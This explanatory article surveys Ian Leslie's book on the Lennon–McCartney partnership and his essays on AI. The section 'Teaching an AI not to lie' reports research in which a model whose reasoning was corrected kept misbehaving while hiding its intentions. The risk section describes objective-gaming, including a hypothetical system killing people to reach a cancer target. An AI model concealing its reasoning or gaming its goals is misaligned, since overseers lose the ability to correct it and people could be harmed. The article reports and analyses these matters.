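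One scene in the essay is almost a trial run for the book. Harrison has walked out, and McCartney, staring into space, says they need a schedule. Lennon answers with jokes and scraps of their old lyrics, including "I Want to Hold Your Hand" and "Ask Me Why". Leslie thinks Lennon is telling McCartney in their private code that he loves him and that they are still in this together. Leslie admits that "we can't know" and that Lennon may just be filling the silence.

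### A love story in songs

In *John & Paul*, Leslie argues that people have misunderstood the partnership because they can describe it only as a friendship or a rivalry. He thinks it was a romance without sex, and that its jealousy and insecurity went into the music. Both men had lost their mothers young. As teenagers they discovered that they could express in a song what they couldn't say aloud, and Leslie told The Irish Times (*The bond between John Lennon and Paul McCartney*, 2025) that it was "a kind of emotional panic room".

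Each chapter uses a song to show how things stood between Lennon and McCartney at the time. The first is "Come Go with Me", which Lennon was singing at a church fete in 1957 on the day they met. He got the words wrong, and McCartney was thrilled. Leslie suggests, in Conversations with Tyler's *Ian Leslie on McCartney, Lennon, and the Greatest Creative Partnership* (2025), that McCartney had realised they didn't have to copy American music faithfully. "Ticket to Ride", from 1965, marks a change in the balance between them. Publishers Weekly's *John & Paul* explains that Lennon had the idea for the song but McCartney made many of the production decisions, and that Lennon was beginning to suspect he needed McCartney more than McCartney needed him.

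The method works best when Leslie can point to something in the recording. In "Help!", the backing singers start each line before Lennon does, and Leslie hears them as friends who know what Lennon is about to say. The band may not have intended that, but a listener can check that the voices come in early.

Leslie's argument is harder to assess when he moves from the songs to the feelings behind them. Lennon wrote "How Do You Sleep?", a vicious attack on McCartney, after the split. Leslie takes it as a sign of attachment, since nobody writes like that about a person who bores them. But if tender songs and cruel songs both count as evidence of love, it isn't obvious what could count against it. Leslie could perhaps answer that indifference would, and that neither man seems to have been indifferent to the other.

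In his *Conversations with Tyler* interview with Leslie, the economist Tyler Cowen proposed that "Baby, You're a Rich Man", from 1967, was the last song Lennon and McCartney truly composed together. Leslie largely conceded this but said they went on helping each other in smaller ways, as when Lennon suggests lyrics for "Get Back" in the documentary. He also thinks each had absorbed the other so thoroughly that Lennon could ask himself what McCartney would do. This makes credit for individual songs very hard to divide, which is one reason Leslie thinks arguments about John versus Paul are ridiculous.

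Leslie did no new interviews for the book and did not search archives for secrets. He thought that people who had told their stories a hundred times were unlikely to add much, and *Get Back* had just provided hours of fresh evidence anyway. In *John & Paul*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he describes the book as "my view rather than an official history". He considered arranging it by theme, but decided that only a chronological story would move people. The first draft took about a year, and he found it miserable because most of what he wrote was "frankly, not very good". Remembering how readers had responded to the two essays kept him going.

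### Reception

The book was a bestseller in Britain and the United States. Libroworld's *John and Paul* shows it on the *Sunday Times* list from the week ending 29 March to the week ending 19 April 2025. London Review Bookshop's *John and Paul* says it also made the *New York Times* list and was longlisted for the Baillie Gifford Prize, a British award for non-fiction. The publisher's blurb on the website of Flying Nun, a New Zealand music retailer, says it was shortlisted for the Penderyn Music Prize. Leslie says the book has been more successful than his earlier ones.

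Reviews of *John & Paul* were mostly very warm. *The Economist* called it "a rich, sensitive reading" of Lennon and McCartney's relationship, according to Leslie's (2025) round-up in *Nine Principles For Success In The Age of AI*. Leslie was happiest with the *New York Times* review by T Bone Burnett, who wrote that he was sorry Lennon wasn't alive to read the book. Burnett, a distinguished musician and producer, had just produced an album for Ringo Starr, so he wasn't a complete outsider. Earls, in *On paper*, found the book "both erudite and engaging". *Rolling Stone*, as quoted on Celadon Books' *JOHN & PAUL* page, traced its "tender, human element" to Leslie's earlier work on human nature.

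Critics mainly doubted how new the book was and questioned whose voices it left out. The British paperback carries a line from the journalist Caitlin Moran calling it "the first new Beatles story in decades". *Paul was the walrus*, a 2025 review in Australian Book Review, responded, "Really?" Leslie says that no major book for general readers had focused on the partnership. The *Los Angeles Times* critic Marc Weingarten more cautiously called it "one of the few" to tell that story in detail.

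Leslie did not interview McCartney because, he says, doing so would have "unbalanced" the story when Lennon could not reply. KQED's *New Book ‘John & Paul’ Explores Complex Ties Between Lennon and McCartney* calls this "a dubious conclusion". The objection has some force, since Leslie makes many claims about what McCartney felt, and only McCartney could correct them. But Leslie had complained in 2020 that Lennon's interviews distorted the story for decades, and a book that relied on McCartney's could have distorted it in the other direction. KQED also asked McCartney's representatives what he thought of the book, and got no reply.

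Leslie could easily have taken McCartney's side, given how the book began. He admits that he has always been "a Paul person", but says the research opened his mind to how extraordinary Lennon was. The *Irish Times* interviewer, also a Paul person, came away liking Lennon more.

In January 2026 a reader asked Leslie what he would write next, and he said he didn't know. *John & Paul* had left him unsure what kind of author he was, and he called it "a kind of beautiful accident" that he couldn't repeat with another pair of musicians. He was toying with one more Beatles idea, "one last job and all that", but wasn't sure it would survive scrutiny. He would eventually like to write another book that tells a single story, but he says good subjects for those are rare.

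## How did AI become a theme, and what does Leslie say about it?

Leslie began writing about AI in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He returned to the subject several times in 2023, then in the spring and summer of 2025, and again in May 2026. In *Nine Principles For Success In The Age of AI*, he admits to having "no expertise in either AI or economics". He wrote it anyway because a friend who is an expert in both told him that nobody really knew what was coming.

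### People who act like machines

The first essay, *The Struggle To Be Human*, is only partly about AI. Leslie finds ChatGPT dazzling and suspects that its release will prove important. He also calls it a machine for "generating plausible bullshit", which isn't entirely an insult, since he thinks the same of anyone's first draft. But he soon turns from the technology to people, and is bothered that they have made themselves so easy to imitate. American students learn to write essays in five paragraphs with approved linking phrases, so an empty essay by a chatbot looks a lot like one of theirs.

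He finds the same thing in films, politics and pop music. Key changes have become rare in hit songs, and the bridge, the contrasting middle section, has almost disappeared. Leslie partly blames Spotify, whose software promotes songs that resemble current hits, so musicians write similar ones. He also points to hip-hop, which emphasizes rhythm more than harmony, and to songwriters who work on screens, who tend to stack up layers of sound instead of asking where the song should go next. Neither of these other causes means musicians have become more robotic, so the missing key changes are weak evidence for his claim.

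His remedy is that people "should strive to be difficult to model", meaning that they should not make a predictable move just because somebody taught it to them. He discussed the essay soon afterwards on a podcast. According to EconTalk's *Ian Leslie on Being Human in the Age of AI*, he worries less about lifelike machines than about robotic people.

A year later, in *Seduced By The Machine*, Leslie (2023) explained how this happens using the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value capture". Somebody who vaguely wants to be healthy downloads a fitness app, starts following its step count, and ends up caring about the steps. Nguyen cites research on American law schools, which had differed considerably until a ranking system led them all to chase the same measures. Applicants stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and aimed for the "best" school. This is better evidence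 than the pop songs, because the researchers could see what changed after the rankings began. But it has little to do with AI, since a ranking printed on paper could do the same damage.

### Questions and novels

In *Answer Machines*, from early 2023, Leslie describes ChatGPT as a competitor inside his head that makes him ask what he is bringing to each piece. He takes the essay's main idea from Kevin Kelly, the founder of *Wired*, who predicted in 2004 that answers would become so easy to get that good questions would be more valuable. Good questions depend on knowledge, as Leslie had argued in *Curious*. He also thinks philosophy, as the study of questions, should become more important. He says AIs "do not understand anything" and never ask questions, "because they only have answers".

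In March 2023, *What machines don't know* (Leslie, 2023) defended the humanities. The novelist and scientist C.P. Snow had complained in 1959 that literary people looked down on science. Leslie, a literature graduate, had always sided with Snow, but he thinks the snobbery has now almost reversed. The study of English and history at American colleges had fallen by a third in ten years. He was drawn to Iris Murdoch's reply to Snow, that literature matters most because "we are moral agents before we are scientists". He thinks AI makes Murdoch more right than she was in 1962, but his explanation is available only to paying subscribers. That May, in *A Ruffian Catch-Up*, Leslie (2023) promised to return to the theme soon.

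In July, Leslie wrote an essay for the Booker Prize's website called *Why AI will never supplant human novelists*. In it, he imagines the novelist Sally Rooney opening the envelope at the 2040 ceremony and announcing that a machine has won. He makes quite a good case for the machine. He argues that every distinguished novelist has a consistent voice, and that anything consistent can be copied to some degree. He adds that originality often comes from combining existing stories and styles, which a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can also do.

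Leslie gives two reasons to doubt that it will happen. One is that these models produce slightly blurred copies of what people have already written. If later models learn from the copies, the quality gets worse each time, so somebody has to keep supplying fresh work. His other reason is that AI can solve puzzles, but good novels are mysteries, written by people who know how it feels to walk barefoot on grass. A detective story is a puzzle because it's over when the reader finds out who did it, while love is a mystery because learning more about it only makes it stranger.

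The first reason seems to conflict with the argument he has just made for AI. If originality often comes from combining existing stories and styles, a model that draws on past work could still produce something new.

Leslie kept returning to the future of writers. On his podcast in June 2025, Leslie (2025) asked the critic James Marriott whether chatbots would make even skilled writers as obsolete as typists. Marriott was quite worried. Leslie later spoke to Jasmine Sun, a technology journalist from San Francisco, who had more faith in human writing.

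In May 2026, "The Serpent in the Grove", a story that AI may have written, was a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and *Granta* published it on its website. It beat 7,806 other entries, according to the New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026). In *Why Writers Should Use AI More*, Leslie (2026) wrote that ChatGPT had "almost certainly" generated it. He pointed to metaphors that make no sense, sentences built on "not x, but y", and overuse of the words "hums" and "quiet". He accepted that human authors also write like this and that nobody knew for certain.

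Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, rated the story 100 per cent AI-generated. Its makers then ran it on every winning story since 2012, and it flagged one from 2025 and three from 2026, including this one. ChatGPT did not exist for most of that period, so the fact that Pangram flagged nothing earlier suggests it doesn't often flag human writing by mistake. But its makers gain from such scandals, as Leslie noted.

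Leslie thinks the judges missed the signs because literary people dislike AI too much to use it, and so never learn what its prose is like. He suggests they ask a chatbot to rewrite a scene from a favourite novel. He still considers fiction "relatively safe". In 2023 he mostly argued that AI novels wouldn't be good enough, but now he says the quality hardly matters, because readers will stop caring about a story once they know that no human wrote it.

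The Common Reader's *The literary world needs to wake up!* called the essay "very nice" but thought this claim had become a platitude. Some people said they could no longer read Philip Larkin's poems after learning how unpleasant he had been, but that didn't last. If AI writing becomes good enough and nobody can tell where it came from, readers may accept the uncertainty. Leslie's claim applies only to readers who know where the writing came from, and the prize judges apparently didn't know.

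### Could AI destroy humanity?

Leslie first looked closely at AI's threat to humanity in April 2023, just after about a thousand AI experts and others had signed an open letter calling for a pause in its development. For *FLASHPOINTS #10* (Leslie, 2023), he interviewed Tom Chivers, a science journalist who had written a book partly about the risk, and asked him a beginner's questions. Leslie said that anyone who takes the threat seriously has to believe both that very powerful, general AI is possible within decades and that there is some reason it would destroy us.

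Chivers replied to the second point that the fear is of AI's competence, not malice. In one experiment, researchers used simulated evolution to produce something that could travel from one point to another. They expected it to grow legs. Instead, the simulation produced a very tall tower with weights on top, which met the target by falling over in the right direction, without doing what the researchers wanted. Chivers imagines a far more capable system with the goal of reducing the number of cancer cells to zero. It might kill everybody if that were easier than curing them.

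He said AI researchers tended to put the chance of a "very bad" outcome between 5 and 15 per cent, though he called the figures murky. Leslie suggested that AI could be a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change. Chivers agreed, because under mainstream climate forecasts the typical person is still better off in 2100 than in 2000.

By June, Leslie described himself as "agnostic overall" and increasingly sceptical about how loosely people in technology used the word "intelligence". In *FLASHPOINTS #12*, Leslie (2023) discussed this with David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had warned that he knew of no case where less intelligent things controlled more intelligent ones. Krakauer thought this was a confusion, like calling a car a faster runner than a person when a flight of stairs would stop it.

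Leslie then put the other side's case. People can worry about both biased algorithms and extinction. It was hard to think of another industry that asked governments to regulate it, so the AI companies were probably not exaggerating the danger. An AI could harm people without turning evil, just by pursuing its objective single-mindedly, and programming one to be both useful and harmless is very hard.

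Krakauer replied that regulation often protects the companies already in a market. He saw no evidence of a risk to human existence, and wanted to reason from precedents such as firearms and nuclear weapons. He said these systems were so far "as dangerous as junk mail". Leslie half agreed, saying he could follow each step of the alarming argument and still end up thinking, "OK, but really…?"

Krakauer had a good point about Hinton's undefined terms, but it doesn't answer Leslie's last argument, which depends on a machine being good at its task, not on it having general intelligence. Insisting on precedent is also an odd way to judge a new technology, since nuclear weapons had no close precedent in 1944.

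Leslie seems to have taken a middle position on AI. In July 2025 his podcast guest was the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who argues that AI is a "cultural technology", like the printing press, and not an agent with a mind of its own. A month later, in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, Leslie (2025) wrote about the rationalists, a movement devoted to clearer thinking, many of whose members fear that superintelligence will wipe out humanity. He said that "Thinking about AI safety is good", but that many technology executives have an essentially religious idea of what is coming, something unknown that will save humanity or destroy it. He may well be right about the executives, but that doesn't tell us much about the risk, because people can believe something for quasi-religious reasons and still be correct.

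### Teaching an AI not to lie

Leslie had asked Chivers whether programmers could just tell every AI not to harm humans. In March 2025 Leslie argued that enforcing a similar instruction, not to lie, might make things worse. Some researchers had proposed making models safer by disrupting the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried that this would train a model to disguise its bad thoughts. Leslie supported this worry with an OpenAI paper, which found that a model whose reasoning was corrected could misbehave as before but hide its intentions.

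The paper reminded him of a study he had described in *Born Liars*. In 2009 Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared two schools with similar pupils in the same part of West Africa. One punished children with scoldings, detentions and loss of privileges. The other followed methods from colonial-era Catholic missionaries. Its staff smacked children for wrong answers and beat them with a wooden bat in front of their classmates for the worst offences, including lying.

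In Leslie's account, the researchers played the peeking game with children aged three to six. Children at the milder school lied about as often as Western children, while those at the harsher school lied more, and even the three-year-olds there kept a straight face when questioned. Some of the older children there guessed wrong on purpose at first, to seem to be working out the answer. Because there were only two schools, something other than the beatings, such as how strict the parents were, could explain part of the difference.

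The analogy works well for incentives. Teachers and engineers can punish only what they notice, so hiding it pays. OpenAI's result fits this.

The comparison works less well for the liars themselves. The children feared the bat and had to keep track of what the researcher believed, whereas Leslie says that AI models have no desires or intentions. He still concludes that deceit is fundamental to human intelligence, so we shouldn't be surprised if machines modelled on our brains try to deceive us. One reader suggested a simpler explanation in a comment, that chatbots learn from text full of human lies and stories about chatbots that turn bad.

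Leslie also goes too far when he says that "any intervention" to eliminate a behaviour gives a model an incentive to hide it. The milder school also punished children, without turning them into expert liars. If the comparison with AI models holds, it is a reason to avoid harsh or clumsy punishment, but not to avoid having rules.

### Will people still have jobs?

*Nine Principles*, from April 2025, assumes that intelligence, "narrowly defined", will soon be cheap, which threatens any job that consists mainly of handling information. Leslie guesses that six qualities will become more valuable: judgement, agency (purpose and drive), physicality (including human presence and laughter), love, self-expression, and deep, intuitive specialised knowledge.

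He gave the first three principles to all his readers and kept the other six for subscribers. "Don't be human slop" means not settling for work that is competent but forgettable. His example for "Impose your personality on your work" is Chopin, who could have sold dry piano exercises to the amateurs of 1830s Paris but wrote études that pianists still perform in concert. The third, "Be difficult to model", comes from the 2022 essay's advice on staying human, which he now applies to staying employed.

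*Best of The Ruffian 2025* lists the post as one of the year's ten most popular (Leslie, 2025). Leslie tells readers to do their jobs better than anyone around them. This is reasonable advice for one ambitious person, but it can't work for everybody, because most people in any office will fail at it.

Two months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs in fields such as law, finance and consulting within five years. Leslie (2025), in *5 Reasons There Won't Be an AI Jobs Apocalypse*, wasn't sure that Amodei was wrong but thought him "madly over-confident". He complained that people like Amodei understand AI systems but not economics or most of the industries they talk about. Leslie had just disclaimed any expertise in economics himself, so part of this criticism applies to him too. He also says that fast growth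 and mass unemployment can't go together because somebody has to buy products such as refrigerators. But governments can give money to people without jobs, and companies buy things too.

Leslie's first reason is better, because it comes from a business he knows. He still sometimes advises on advertising projects. When he has nothing to say in a meeting, he says something that seems banal to him, to remind people he is there. Surprisingly often, they treat it as a remarkable insight, and he doesn't think they are only being polite. Years of struggling to do the job well have left him with assumptions he no longer notices, so he finds things obvious that they don't.

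Leslie calls this implicit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge on a slide or into an AI's training data, but implicit knowledge is much harder to pass on, because they often don't realise they have it until they need it. They get it by doing the work and making mistakes, and Leslie doesn't know where an AI would pick it up. He thinks it also lets somebody notice that the client is asking the wrong question.

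Leslie's argument is weak where it moves from saying that nobody can write a skill down to saying that a machine can't learn it. His example is that most people can tell hot water from cold by the sound of the tap. They learned this from many examples, not from a rule, and machine learning works the same way. Krakauer had told him in 2023 that language models were "statistical intuition engines", with plenty of other people's experience but few principles.

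Leslie allows for this himself. He writes that AIs don't learn on the job as people do, "not yet anyway", and that perhaps they will one day be able to question the problem in front of them. So his argument gives a reason to doubt Amodei's five-year timeline, but not to think the jobs are safe for good.

Leslie's argument also does little to reassure new graduates, who have no years of experience to draw on, even though Amodei was talking about entry-level jobs. If people gain implicit knowledge only through trial and error at work, firms that stop hiring juniors will eventually run short of experts. Leslie notes that unemployment among American graduates had already risen sharply, especially in technical fields such as computer science, though that rise could have other causes.

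His second reason is that simple jobs turn out to be complicated. In 2017 Elon Musk filled Tesla's California factory with robots and productivity fell, so he had a hole cut in the side of the building to get them out quickly. The example comes from only one factory, and it involves welding machines rather than ones that write.

Leslie (2026) approaches work from another direction in *Why Do People Run Marathons, Write Songs, and Do Maths?*, published in May. He compares the London Marathon with a half-marathon in Beijing, where a robot beat the human world record by seven minutes. He finds the Beijing contest ridiculous, since cars could already beat human runners. In London, 60,000 people finished the race in front of about 750,000 spectators, and 1.3 million applied for the following year. They wanted to compare themselves with other people and to be among them, not to see somebody cover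 the distance as fast as possible. Leslie suggests that we may learn something from this about the future of work.

The economist Adam Ozimek had made a similar case in February, in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026). He argues that parts of the economy rely on human contact, including jobs that technology could in theory have replaced long ago. That is a reason for optimism about nurses and singers, but much less so about junior lawyers, whose clients mostly want the contract to be right. The marathon is also an awkward model for employment, because almost nobody gets paid to run it. Leslie's reasoning could explain why people will keep writing songs and doing mathematics when machines can do both, but it doesn't explain who will pay them.
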